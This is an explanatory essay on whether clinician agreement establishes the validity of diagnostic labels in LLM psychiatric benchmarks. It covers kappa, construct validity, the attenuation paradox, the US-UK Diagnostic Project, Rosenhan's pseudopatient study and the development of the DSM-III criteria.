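# Clinician agreement and the validity of diagnostic labels in LLM benchmarks

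## What agreement and validity mean, and why one does not prove the other

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key that researchers use to score and compare models. Several research groups have built benchmarks for psychiatric diagnosis. In these, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads a case description or a conversation between a doctor and a patient and names a mental disorder. The answer counts as correct if it matches the label, which is the diagnosis the benchmark treats as right for that case. The label cannot be calculated, and no blood test can settle whether a person has major depression, so the builders rely on clinicians to write the cases, check them or agree on a diagnosis.

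*LingxiDiagBench* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026), a benchmark of psychiatric consultations in Chinese, lists the shortage of "clinician-verified diagnostic labels" as one of the obstacles to progress in the field. The models tested distinguished depression from anxiety with up to 92.3% accuracy, but reached at most 28.5% when choosing among twelve diagnostic categories. If a newer model scored 95% on the twelve-way task, the score would show that the model reproduces the labels. To conclude that it can detect the disorders, we would also need evidence that the labels correctly identify them, and clinicians' approval of the labels may or may not provide that evidence.

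Other benchmarks have the same gap. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) observes that AI researchers often report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 53.4% of 445 LLM benchmarks came with any evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Validity is harder to establish in psychiatry than in most fields because the experts who supply the answers disagree about what the disorders are.

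Most psychiatric labels come from one of two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), and the World Health Organization publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers all of medicine. The ICD is largely a tool for counting cases. *Foundations for a realist ontology of mental disease* explains that patients with the same type of disease should receive the same code so that officials can compare how common a disease is in different hospitals and countries. Since its third edition in 1980, the DSM has consisted mainly of operational criteria, which are explicit rules for which symptoms count toward a diagnosis, how many a patient needs, how long they must last, and what excludes the diagnosis. For example, a diagnosis of major depression currently requires at least five of nine listed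 symptoms within the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest.

*Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025) describes a widely shared verdict on the DSM: clinicians who use it reach the same diagnosis more consistently than their predecessors did, but critics doubt that its categories identify groups of patients who share a condition. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, consistency is called reliability and correctness is called validity.

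### Agreement and kappa

Agreement, or inter-rater reliability, is the degree to which clinicians judging the same case independently give the same diagnosis. Only blind labelling, in which clinicians see neither the intended label nor each other's answers, measures this cleanly. A clinician who reads a case with its label attached and approves it is verifying the label, and may have been influenced by seeing it.

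The obvious measure of agreement, the share of cases on which two clinicians match, can be very misleading. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section from a medical statistics textbook, gives an invented example with 100 subjects. Observer A says "yes" to 20 and "no" to 80, while Observer C says "no" to everyone. They match on 80 subjects, even though C's answers carry no information about any of them.

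Jacob Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes out the matches that would turn up by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of matches expected if each clinician gave the same proportion of "yes" answers but without regard to the patient. For example, suppose two clinicians assess 100 patients for depression. Both diagnose it in 40 patients, both rule it out in another 40, and they disagree on the remaining 20, with each clinician alone saying "yes" to ten. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each clinician said "yes" to half the patients, so by chance both would say "yes" to a quarter of them and both would say "no" to another quarter, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance (0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30) by the most that was possible beyond chance (1 − 0.50 = 0.50), which gives 0.60.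 For Bland's observers A and C, kappa is exactly 0.

Two scales are commonly used to describe these numbers in words. Landis and Koch call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", those up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Altman calls the top two bands "good" and "very good". Bland treats both scales as rough guides, since what counts as good depends on what the assessment is for.

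Kappa also depends on who is in the sample. Bland gives a formula for the simple case in which every observer has the same probability of being right about every subject. If that probability is 90% and half the patients have the disorder, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% have it, kappa drops to 0.25, although the clinicians are just as accurate. Clinicians will therefore tend to reach a higher kappa on a test set with equal numbers of common and rare disorders than on the patients they see in an ordinary week. This makes kappas hard to compare between studies, and it can make clinicians look either worse or better than they are.

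A respectable kappa can support only a modest conclusion. Transactional analysis is a school of psychotherapy that sorts what people say into the roles of "adult", "parent" and "child". In a study Bland reports, ten of its practitioners watched videos of people with anorexia talking with their families and sorted 40 statements into these roles. A version of kappa for more than two raters came to 0.43, far above what chance would produce, and Bland concludes that the analysts' assessments are not random. That seems to be as much as the result supports, since it shows that the analysts had a common way of sorting statements. Even a kappa of 0.95 would not have shown whether the three roles correspond to anything in the speakers.

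### Construct validity

Major depression is a construct, something clinicians infer from signs because it cannot be observed directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a label or a score as a measure of the construct it names. A committee on test standards introduced the term to psychology in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave it its classic treatment. The paper dealt with tests of qualities that have no fully trustworthy measure.

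Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A tester who wants only to predict sweating need only report that correlation. A tester who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety must also consider other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat over exams. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It correlates with neither social class nor career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. No single result is conclusive, but confidence grows as a theory of anxiety correctly predicts a varied set of findings. Cronbach and Meehl call the laws that relate a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network, and on their account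 this network gives the construct its meaning.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss using a psychiatrist's judgement as the standard for a test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a certain drawing test are compulsively rigid, and uses psychiatrists' ratings of rigidity as the standard. One psychiatrist has rated an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be as good a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. Calling the rating "the criterion" and the dots "the test" assumes that somebody has already shown the psychiatrist's judgement to be the better measure. A benchmark label is also a measurement, and somebody has to show that it is a good one.

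Expert judgement can still be a reasonable place to start. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch, and accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched what they felt. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading every time, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch. Intelligence tests were also accepted at first because they agreed with schoolteachers' judgements, and people later trusted the tests over the teachers. Clinicians' diagnoses could serve as the same kind of initial standard. But thermometers and intelligence tests came to be trusted over the original judgements only because further evidence came from outside those judgements.

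Psychiatrists use the term "validator" for evidence from outside the diagnostic criteria that bears on a diagnosis, such as family history, the course of the illness, response to treatment or a laboratory finding. *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories* (Miriam Solomon, 2022) traces the language of validation in psychiatry to a group at Washington University in St. Louis that was also writing operational criteria. Two of its members, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, proposed five kinds of evidence in 1970. Kendell and Jablensky list them in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* as clinical description, laboratory studies, delimitation from other disorders, follow-up studies and family studies. A study group for the DSM-5 later worked with eleven validators, listed in *How research on the meta-structure of psychopathology aids in understanding biological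 correlates*, including genetic factors, early adversity, biomarkers, course and treatment.

Some items on these lists are less independent of the criteria than others. Similar symptoms are among the eleven, and clinical description comes first in Robins and Guze's five, but a committee that writes criteria also starts from symptoms. Finding that patients who meet the criteria have similar symptoms therefore shows little more than that the criteria selected for those symptoms. Evidence from relatives, later relapses and laboratory samples is stronger, because nobody used it to select the patients.

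*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler, rival account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A mercury thermometer, for example, is valid because heat makes the mercury expand. Correlations with other things may help a researcher find out whether a test is valid, but they are not part of what validity means. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study the process that leads from the attribute to the score.

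Under Cronbach and Meehl's account, depression can be a somewhat vague construct, and a label can have more or less validity as evidence builds up. Borsboom and colleagues' account requires the claim that depression exists and causes the answers patients give in an interview. Many psychiatrists would hesitate to say that depression exists as a distinct thing. Under either account, agreement is not enough to establish validity. Two clinicians may agree because the patient has a real disorder, but their agreement could have other explanations.

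### Why low agreement limits validity

Agreement still matters, for a mathematical reason. Classical test theory treats every score as a true part plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from the true part, and researchers can estimate it from the correlation between two independent ratings of the same people. Let X be a diagnostic rating and Y some outside criterion, say the number of weeks a patient spends ill over the following year. Random errors in X and Y make both measures more spread out without making them move together, so they dilute the correlation:

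observed correlation of X and Y = correlation of their true parts × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The correlation of the true parts cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.60 for the diagnosis and 0.80 for the outcome, the ceiling is √0.48, or about 0.69, even if the disorder determines the outcome completely. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* states that a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's own reliability, however well the researcher measures the criterion, and that in practice the correlation usually falls well short of this limit.

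*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows this dilution in real data. Researchers took pairs of psychological measures, removed some of the data to lower reliability to chosen levels, and recalculated the correlation between the two measures a thousand times. At low reliability, the average correlation was below the true one. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, add that unreliable measures shrink the observed differences between groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers, and that some earlier studies wrongly suggested otherwise.

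This is a good reason for benchmark builders to care about agreement. In the example with 100 patients, where both clinicians said "yes" equally often, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their answers, 0.60. A model scored against one of those clinicians' labels could reach a correlation of only about 0.77, even if its answers matched the underlying truth perfectly. Noisy labels therefore make good models look mediocre, and make it harder to tell a good model from a slightly better one.

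But the formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated. If the diagnosis and the outside criterion contain the same mistake, that mistake can make them correlate. For example, a questionnaire that repeats the diagnostic criteria in simpler words will agree closely with a diagnosis based on those criteria, whether or not the criteria are valid.

### Two clinicians who share a rule

Clinicians can also share a mistake, in which case even very high agreement is little evidence of what the patients have. Suppose two clinicians use the same rule of thumb to assess 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have a certain disorder. The rule might count tiredness, poor sleep and weight loss without checking for physical illness, so that it flags people with other diseases and misses people with the disorder who sleep and eat normally. It flags 300 patients, but only 150 of them have the disorder, so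 it misses the other 150 who do. Each clinician misapplies the rule at random in 2% of cases, independently of the other.

The two clinicians agree when both follow the rule or both slip, which happens in 96.08% of cases. Each says "yes" to 308 people, so chance agreement is about 57.4%. Kappa is (0.961 − 0.574) / (1 − 0.574), or about 0.91, which is in the top band of either scale. Yet 158 of each clinician's 308 positive labels are wrong, and each clinician says "no" to half the people who have the disorder.

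Two other hypothetical clinicians assess the same 1,000 cases. They recognise the disorder itself rather than relying on a faulty rule, and they also make random errors in 2% of cases.

| | Clinicians who share the faulty rule | Clinicians who recognise the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the two | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Positive labels from each clinician | 308 | 308 |
| Positive labels that are right | 150 | 294 |
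| People with the disorder who get a "no" | 150 | 6 |
| Correct labels out of 1,000 | 692 | 980 |

The two pairs would produce the same expected counts of joint "yes", joint "no" and split decisions, so a researcher who had only those counts could not tell which pair had done the labelling. Adding more clinicians would not help much. A panel big enough to cancel out every slip would reproduce the faulty rule perfectly, and kappa between the panel's labels and the truth would rise only from 0.27 to 0.29.

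High agreement between clinicians is strong evidence of accuracy if their errors are independent, because they would be very unlikely to keep making the same mistake separately. Defenders of expert labels are therefore right to give agreement some weight. But psychiatrists who label a benchmark have often read the same manual and are looking at the same text, with the same information missing, so they may make the same mistakes. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar distinction when discussing judges who match personality descriptions to people. Very high consistency between the judges shows that they are using the same network of ideas, but only very high success in the matching shows that the network is reliable.

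A model that had learned the faulty rule would match 98% of the labels given by a clinician in the first pair. A model that recognised the disorder without error would match 69.2%, the same score as a program that always answers "no".

These figures are invented, and a rule that is wrong about half the patients it flags is an extreme case, so they don't show how inaccurate real psychiatric labels are. Revealing a shared error would take information that doesn't depend on the shared rule, such as a thyroid test for the tired patients or a check on how the unflagged patients were doing two years later.

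### The attenuation paradox

Although reliability sets a ceiling on validity, test theorists found in the 1940s that raising reliability can lower validity. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) retells Ledyard Tucker's 1946 argument. If a test's questions are all equally difficult and are made more reliable until they correlate perfectly, anyone who passes one question passes them all, so the only possible scores are full marks and zero. The test is then perfectly consistent, but its scores no longer separate average students from very good ones. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954.

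The problem arises more commonly when test designers choose what to measure. In *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) explain that a designer who keeps only the items that correlate most strongly with each other ends up with a narrow set of near-duplicates. The test becomes more consistent but no longer covers parts of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl had earlier warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity." Steger and colleagues treat consistency and breadth as a trade-off. They used an algorithm to assemble three 75-item tests from one pool of questions about health: one for consistency, one for breadth of content and one for a compromise between the two.

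The same thing can happen with diagnostic criteria, though only by analogy, since the original paradox concerned test items. Clinicians will differ on whether a patient's sadness is out of proportion to a loss, because that is hard to judge, but they can easily count how many nights the patient slept badly. Dropping the hard question and keeping the easy one will make clinicians agree more, but it will also make the diagnosis less valid if the hard question was the one that distinguished illness from grief.

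The formula from the previous part shows how reliability can rise while validity falls. Suppose a broad diagnostic rating has a reliability of 0.70 and its true part correlates 0.80 with the condition. The rating itself then correlates 0.80 × √0.70, or about 0.67, with the condition. A narrower version has a reliability of 0.95, but its true part correlates only 0.50 with the condition, so the rating correlates about 0.49. The highest correlation that reliability allows has risen from 0.84 to 0.97, but the actual correlation has fallen. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* adds that Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability statistic for questionnaires, is only a lower bound, so a varied questionnaire can have a poor alpha and be more reliable than it looks.

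Researchers disagree about how much the attenuation paradox matters in practice. Replying to Loevinger the same year, Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, accepted that the paradox survives when a more suitable statistic is used. But he found that it covers a smaller range of cases, and thought that people greatly overestimated how often it arises in ordinary aptitude and achievement tests. On the other side, *To Check or Not to Check?* rejects a published checklist's rule that a tool "cannot be valid unless shown reliable", arguing that researchers often have to choose between reliability and validity, especially when an instrument covers several facets of unequal reliability. The paradox is probably a minor concern for a spelling test, because everyone agrees on what spelling is, but it is a larger one for a construct with disputed boundaries,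 where nobody can be sure which parts are safe to cut.

Benchmark builders can narrow a measure by selecting cases, even if they don't change the criteria. If they discard every case on which clinicians disagree, agreement on the rest will look excellent, but the benchmark will contain fewer of the ambiguous patients who make diagnosis difficult.

### Two readings of "measures the disorder"

The claim that a benchmark measures whether a model can diagnose depression can mean two things. The criteria reading is that the model can determine whether a text describes someone who meets the criteria for depression. The condition reading is that the model can determine whether a person has the condition the criteria are meant to identify. These are different inferences from the same score, and Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates only "a principle for making inferences", not the test itself.

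The criteria reading is a respectable aim. It is the stated purpose of *MentalBench* (2026), a benchmark built around the DSM, to evaluate how well models apply diagnostic criteria in controlled, made-up scenarios. Clinicians and insurers apply those criteria every day, and a model that misapplies them is of little use in a clinic. Clinician agreement is also much better evidence on this reading, because the criteria are public rules, and when trained readers independently find that a text satisfies them, little is left to dispute. If the rule that the two clinicians shared in the example had been the official criterion, their labels would have been 98% correct on the criteria reading. The 150 false positives and 150 missed cases are errors only relative to the condition that the rule was supposed to track.

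In *DSM disorders and their criteria* (2017), the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler argues for an indexical view, under which diagnostic criteria are fallible signs of a disorder that remains a hypothesis. He rejects the constitutive view, under which having a disorder is nothing more than meeting its criteria. If the constitutive view were true, the two readings would nearly coincide, and the only remaining question would be whether the text left out something that the criteria require. The history of the manual supports Kendler's view. The DSM-III committee picked its criteria from a larger pool of possible symptoms, and later committees revised them, which makes sense only if criteria can be wrong about something. Studies of major depression have also found that symptoms outside the DSM list perform about as well as those on it. Kendler thinks the constitutive view caught on partly because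 the criteria are official and partly because psychiatry lacks a clear account of what goes wrong in the body.

The constitutive view is more plausible for some diagnoses. As *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* points out, a painless inflamed appendix is still appendicitis, but saying that someone has panic disorder and has never had a panic attack sounds contradictory. Panic attacks seem to be part of what the term means. A defender of the indexical view can reply that a name may describe a thing without defining it, since Dartmouth would still be Dartmouth if the River Dart changed course. This reply works better for schizophrenia or depression, where one can imagine discovering a cause and then reclassifying patients, than for panic disorder.

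Criteria can also both define a condition and detect it, at least for a time. In the eighteenth century, doctors could define and recognise angina pectoris only by symptoms such as chest pain and collapse. Over the next two hundred years, they connected these symptoms with the coronary arteries and then with dying heart muscle. Today they can confirm a heart attack with an electrocardiogram, a scan or a blood test, so the symptoms have become evidence for something doctors can check in other ways. Most psychiatric diagnoses still have no such independent check, which is why the condition reading is so hard to test and why it is tempting to settle for the criteria.

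If a benchmark's labels are meant to identify the condition a patient has, they need validators, such as the patient's family history, response to treatment, and health a year later. A synthetic dialogue, a doctor-patient conversation that a language model writes from a patient profile, has no real patient from whom to collect this evidence. Clinicians can only check the dialogue against the diagnostic criteria.

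## Diagnosis before explicit criteria: New York, London and the pseudopatients

Before 1980 the DSM had no checklists. It described each disorder in a few sentences and left clinicians to judge whether a patient fitted the description. Nesse and Stein (2012), in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, quote the DSM-II's description of depressive neurosis as "an excessive reaction of depression" to an inner conflict or a loss. They ask whether depression after the loss of a favourite cat is excessive, and imagine one diagnostician answering "yes" and another "obviously not".

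Psychiatrists knew they often disagreed. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and gave the same specific diagnosis in 54% of cases, a higher rate than comparable earlier studies had found. When both psychiatrists said they were certain, agreement rose to 81%. Their confidence was a fair guide to whether a colleague would agree, but not necessarily to whether the diagnosis was right.

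### The US-UK Diagnostic Project

Hospital statistics from the 1960s showed a more systematic disagreement. American hospitals recorded far more schizophrenia than British ones, while British hospitals recorded more affective disorders, which include depression and mania. Either the two countries had different patients or their psychiatrists used the diagnostic terms differently. There was some reason to suspect the second explanation, because psychoanalysis influenced American psychiatry much more than British psychiatry, and American training put less weight on describing symptoms carefully.

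Psychiatrists from the US-UK Diagnostic Project interviewed newly admitted patients in New York and London, using the same structured interview, and compared their own diagnoses with the hospitals'. Most of the gap between the cities disappeared in the project's diagnoses, because the hospitals had been labelling fairly similar patients differently.

This result does not show that the London hospitals were right. The project's psychiatrists also shared a way of diagnosing, and their interview came from London. A team that had standardised on New York habits might have removed the difference between the cities just as well, by diagnosing schizophrenia more often in both.

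To compare the two professions, the project had American and British psychiatrists diagnose the same patients. Kendell and five colleagues published the results in 1971 as *The Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*. They showed videotaped interviews with three American and five English patients to large groups of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and around the British Isles. Everyone who watched a tape saw the same patient give the same answers, so neither the patients nor the interviewers could explain a difference in diagnosis.

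American and British psychiatrists disagreed badly about some of the patients, and they did so in a consistent direction. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists regarded as depressive illness, and substantial parts of what they regarded as manic illness, neurotic illness and personality disorder. The American audiences were applying a broader concept, since random errors would not produce that pattern.

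A study confined to one country could easily have missed the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of American psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia from a certain tape and 10% diagnose mania, while 10% of British psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia and 90% diagnose mania. Two randomly chosen psychiatrists from the same country will agree 82% of the time, but an American and a Briton will agree only 18% of the time. A researcher who recruited only in New York would therefore report good agreement.

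The two clinicians with a faulty rule in the previous section were in the same position, except that here there was a second group with a different rule. Comparing the groups revealed the difference, but it could not show which group had the better concept of schizophrenia. That would have required validators, such as whether the disputed patients' course of illness or response to drugs matched what doctors expected in schizophrenia or in mania.

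Diagnostic habits may also differ within a country. Copeland, Cooper and colleagues (1971), in *Differences in Usage of Diagnostic Labels amongst Psychiatrists in the British Isles*, used three taped interviews to compare psychiatrists who had trained at different British centres. If training shapes diagnosis, a panel from a single teaching hospital could agree because its members share diagnostic habits, just as a panel from a single country does.

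### Kappas for the old diagnoses

Many earlier agreement studies reported simple percentages, without correcting for chance. In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1974), Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss, of the New York State Psychiatric Institute, recalculated the results of existing studies as kappas. They began with the distinction between reliability and validity, and concentrated on reliability.

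*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the 1974 kappas: 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders as a group. Spitzer and Fleiss counted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory, a stricter standard than that of Landis and Koch, who would call all three figures "moderate".

Agreement was rated satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome (mental symptoms caused by damage or disease in the brain) and alcoholism. For schizophrenia it was rated no better than fair. In the three satisfactory categories, a clinician can use an intelligence test, a neurological examination or a history of drinking as well as the patient's account of their own mind. That may be why clinicians agreed on them, although easily observed signs would produce agreement whether or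 not the category was valid.

The low kappas were a problem for research as well as for patients. If we use kappa as the reliability in the formula from the previous section, a diagnosis of schizophrenia could correlate at most about 0.75 with any outside measure, and a diagnosis of affective disorder at most 0.64.

### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

Spitzer and Fleiss had documented disagreement, but the most famous attack on psychiatric diagnosis in these years concerned a case on which hospitals agreed. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places*, Rosenhan (1973), a professor of psychology and law at Stanford, asked whether the characteristics that lead to a diagnosis are in the patient or in the surroundings where an observer meets them. He proposed to find out by getting people with no history of serious psychiatric symptoms into psychiatric hospitals.

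Eight people, including Rosenhan, sought admission to 12 hospitals in five American states, some old and shabby, some new, some research-oriented. Each pseudopatient phoned for an appointment and then told the admissions office that they had been hearing voices. They said the voices were often unclear but seemed to say "empty", "hollow" and "thud". They gave false names and, where necessary, false occupations, but otherwise described their lives truthfully. Once on the ward, they behaved normally and told staff that the voices had gone.

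All 12 hospitals admitted the pseudopatients, and 11 diagnosed schizophrenia. The twelfth, the only private hospital in the sample, diagnosed manic-depressive psychosis from the same complaint. The pseudopatients stayed between 7 and 52 days, 19 on average. According to Rosenhan, no staff member questioned whether they had been ill, but 35 of the 118 patients on the admissions wards voiced suspicions during the first three stays. Retellings often get these figures wrong. Nesse and Stein, for example, write of 12 pseudopatients who were all diagnosed with schizophrenia.

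As a study of agreement, this comes close to blind labelling, because the doctors at one hospital did not know what another hospital had decided. If the 12 admissions count as 12 judgements of one case, 55 of the 66 pairs of judgements match (83%), even though none of the people had the disorder.

Kappa would not have shown that the hospitals agreed, let alone that they were wrong. Nearly all the diagnoses were "schizophrenia", so the chance agreement calculated from them is about 85%, and kappa is slightly below zero. Kappa is informative only when the sample contains different kinds of patient. In a larger sample that also included people with depression, dementia and alcoholism, the hospitals' matching diagnoses of the pseudopatients would have helped to raise kappa, even though they were all wrong.

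Rosenhan also described how a diagnosis affected the way staff interpreted other information about a patient. One pseudopatient had been close to his mother and distant from his father as a child, but this reversed as he grew up. He got on well with his wife, apart from occasional angry exchanges, and rarely spanked his children. The hospital's case summary, prepared after his discharge, described this as a long history of "considerable ambivalence in close relationships". A clinician who verifies a benchmark case with its label attached could similarly read ordinary details as signs of the labelled disorder.

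In a second experiment, Rosenhan warned the staff of a research and teaching hospital that one or more pseudopatients would seek admission during the next three months, but he sent none. Staff rated 193 new patients. For 41 of them, at least one staff member was highly confident that the patient was an impostor. At least one psychiatrist suspected 23, and a psychiatrist and another staff member both suspected 19. Rosenhan concluded that a diagnostic process so open to large errors "cannot be a very reliable one."

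### Spitzer's reply

Spitzer answered Rosenhan in a 1975 symposium in the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* and expanded his criticism in *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1976), where he argued that detecting a liar and detecting an illness are different tasks. A psychiatrist who believes a false report of voices is still responding to what the patient says and does. He borrowed an analogy from the psychiatrist Seymour Kety. If someone secretly drank a quart of blood and then vomited it in an emergency room, the staff would diagnose a bleeding ulcer, and nobody would conclude that medicine cannot diagnose ulcers.

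Spitzer then considered which diagnoses the admitting doctors could have made. The pseudopatients had no fever, confusion, drug use or recent shock, and no pronounced disturbance of mood. They had no visible motive for faking, and their asking to be admitted suggested that the voices distressed them. Spitzer thought schizophrenia was the only official diagnosis left. He admitted that he would have noticed the lack of other symptoms but would probably have diagnosed schizophrenia anyway.

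In a passage that Spitzer quotes, Rosenhan objected that the doctors had diagnosed a disorder from one symptom when they could simply have recorded that the patient was hallucinating. Spitzer replied that he had no objection if Rosenhan meant they should have used "diagnosis deferred", a category that was available but rarely used.

Spitzer's most original evidence concerned the discharge diagnoses. In the 1973 paper, the hospitals discharged the pseudopatients with schizophrenia "in remission", which Rosenhan took as proof that the label had stuck. Spitzer checked how often real patients received that description. His own hospital had discharged more than 300 people with schizophrenia in a year and never used the code for remission, and he found the phrase or an equivalent in only one of the last 100 discharge summaries. His assistant telephoned 12 other hospitals, of which 11 never used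 it or used it for a handful of patients a year, and one estimated 7%. The staff had apparently noticed that the pseudopatients were well and so gave them an unusual diagnosis.

This is a strong reply to the claim that staff saw only what the setting led them to expect, but it is weaker if Rosenhan's later account is correct. In 1975 he wrote that eight of the pseudopatients left "in remission", one "asymptomatic" and three "improved", and a hospital might describe patients as "improved" while still considering them ill. Spitzer found the discrepancy puzzling.

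He was also right that the reliability of a diagnostic procedure depends on the population it is applied to. Rosenhan's results can't be used to estimate the error rate for ordinary patients, few of whom lie about their symptoms. Spitzer thought that the warning about impostors practically guaranteed the outcome of the second experiment. He agreed with Rosenhan that distortions like the one in the family history happened all the time, but he blamed clinicians' attachment to unproven theories rather than the diagnostic label.

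Rosenhan also wrote that psychiatric diagnoses, unlike most medical ones, "are maintained by consensus alone." Spitzer answered by distinguishing whether a patient has been correctly diagnosed from whether the diagnosis is a useful category. A glucose tolerance test can confirm that a patient has diabetes, but it takes studies of the course, causes and treatment of diabetes to show that the category is useful. He argued that psychiatry had such studies, including evidence of separate genetic influences on schizophrenia and manic-depressive illness, and trials favouring tranquillisers for schizophrenia and lithium for mania. He conceded that, outside the organic brain disorders, psychiatry had no laboratory test to confirm a patient's diagnosis. This makes Kety's analogy less reassuring, because doctors can check whether a patient has an ulcer.

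### Doubts about the study

Spitzer wanted to read the original admission notes to see what the pseudopatients had told the doctors. Rosenhan had the notes but put off sending them until he had finished analysing them for a book. He also refused to name the hospitals, saying he wanted to protect them, so nobody outside the study could check it.

The journalist Susannah Cahalan examined Rosenhan's files for *The Great Pretender* (2019) and could not trace most of the pseudopatients. She found in the record of Rosenhan's own admission that he had reported more symptoms than the three words in the published protocol, which would make the doctors' diagnosis much less surprising. *Distillations*, a history of science podcast, describes the study as "full of inconsistencies". Psychology textbooks nonetheless used it for decades. Spitzer counted 15 that cited it in the 1970s, 12 of them uncritically,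 and Fradera (2017), in *Textbook fail*, reported that textbooks were still presenting it without criticism.

Rosenhan's figures are therefore poor evidence of how American hospitals behaved in the early 1970s, and so is the 83% agreement calculated from them. But even if the study did not happen as reported, Spitzer's own analysis shows that clinicians can apply explicit criteria correctly, agree with each other and still diagnose a healthy person. He was by then developing the Research Diagnostic Criteria, a set of explicit rules of the kind that the DSM-III would adopt, and he applied them to the pseudopatients as Rosenhan had described them. A "probable" diagnosis of schizophrenia required at least one of eight listed symptoms, an illness lasting at least two weeks, and no prominent manic or depressive syndrome. Voices speaking to the patient counted as one of the eight symptoms, and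 Rosenhan had told Spitzer that the pseudopatients claimed to have heard voices for three weeks, so Spitzer concluded that they met the criteria for "probable" schizophrenia.

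## The DSM-III criteria and their field trials, 1972 to 1980

Under an earlier set of rules, the pseudopatients would not have met the criteria for schizophrenia. The Feighner criteria, which psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis published in 1972, required at least six months of symptoms with no return to the patient's earlier level of functioning. The pseudopatients' three weeks of voices had been enough only because Spitzer's Research Diagnostic Criteria asked for two. Doctors following either set would have agreed with each other. They would have diagnosed "probable" schizophrenia every time under Spitzer's rules and never under the St. Louis rules, so whether they were right depended on the required duration. (A pseudopatient who claimed seven months of voices and a ruined career might have got past the St. Louis rules too.)

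The six-month requirement came from a view of diagnostic validity that two of the St. Louis psychiatrists, Robins and Guze, had set out in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970). The paper proposed the five kinds of evidence listed earlier, and Robins and Guze expected researchers to keep revising a diagnosis using this evidence. If many patients with a diagnosis later turned out to have some other illness, the original group was probably a mixture, and researchers should redraw its boundaries and start again.

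Robins and Guze tried this on schizophrenia. Some patients with the diagnosis deteriorated over the years while others recovered, and it was unclear whether those who recovered had a milder form of the same illness. From follow-up and family studies, Robins and Guze concluded that good-prognosis "schizophrenia" was a different illness and that clinicians could validly separate the two groups. Their conclusion later supported the DSM-III's distinction between schizophrenia and schizophreniform disorder, which has similar symptoms but doesn't last as long.

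However, including duration in the criteria makes a poor outcome weaker evidence that the category is valid. People who have already been ill for six months are more likely to stay ill than people who fell ill last week, whatever their illness. Researchers therefore have to rely more on family studies and laboratory findings.

### From St. Louis to the DSM-III

The Feighner criteria began as a literature review. John Feighner, a junior trainee, suggested it in 1967, and six authors then met for about nine months and settled each set of criteria by consensus. For depression, they started from a 1957 study by Cassidy and colleagues, which had required a statement of changed mood and six of ten symptoms. Cassidy was asked years later why the study had required six, and replied, "It sounded about right." The six authors dropped constipation because most constipated people are not depressed, added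 guilt, and set a new threshold of five symptoms out of eight.

The finished criteria covered 14 disorders, and clinicians could record a patient who fitted none of them as "undiagnosed". *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) reports that Guze and colleagues did this for as many as a third of their cases. This option probably improved agreement on the remaining diagnoses, because clinicians didn't have to force unclear patients into a category.

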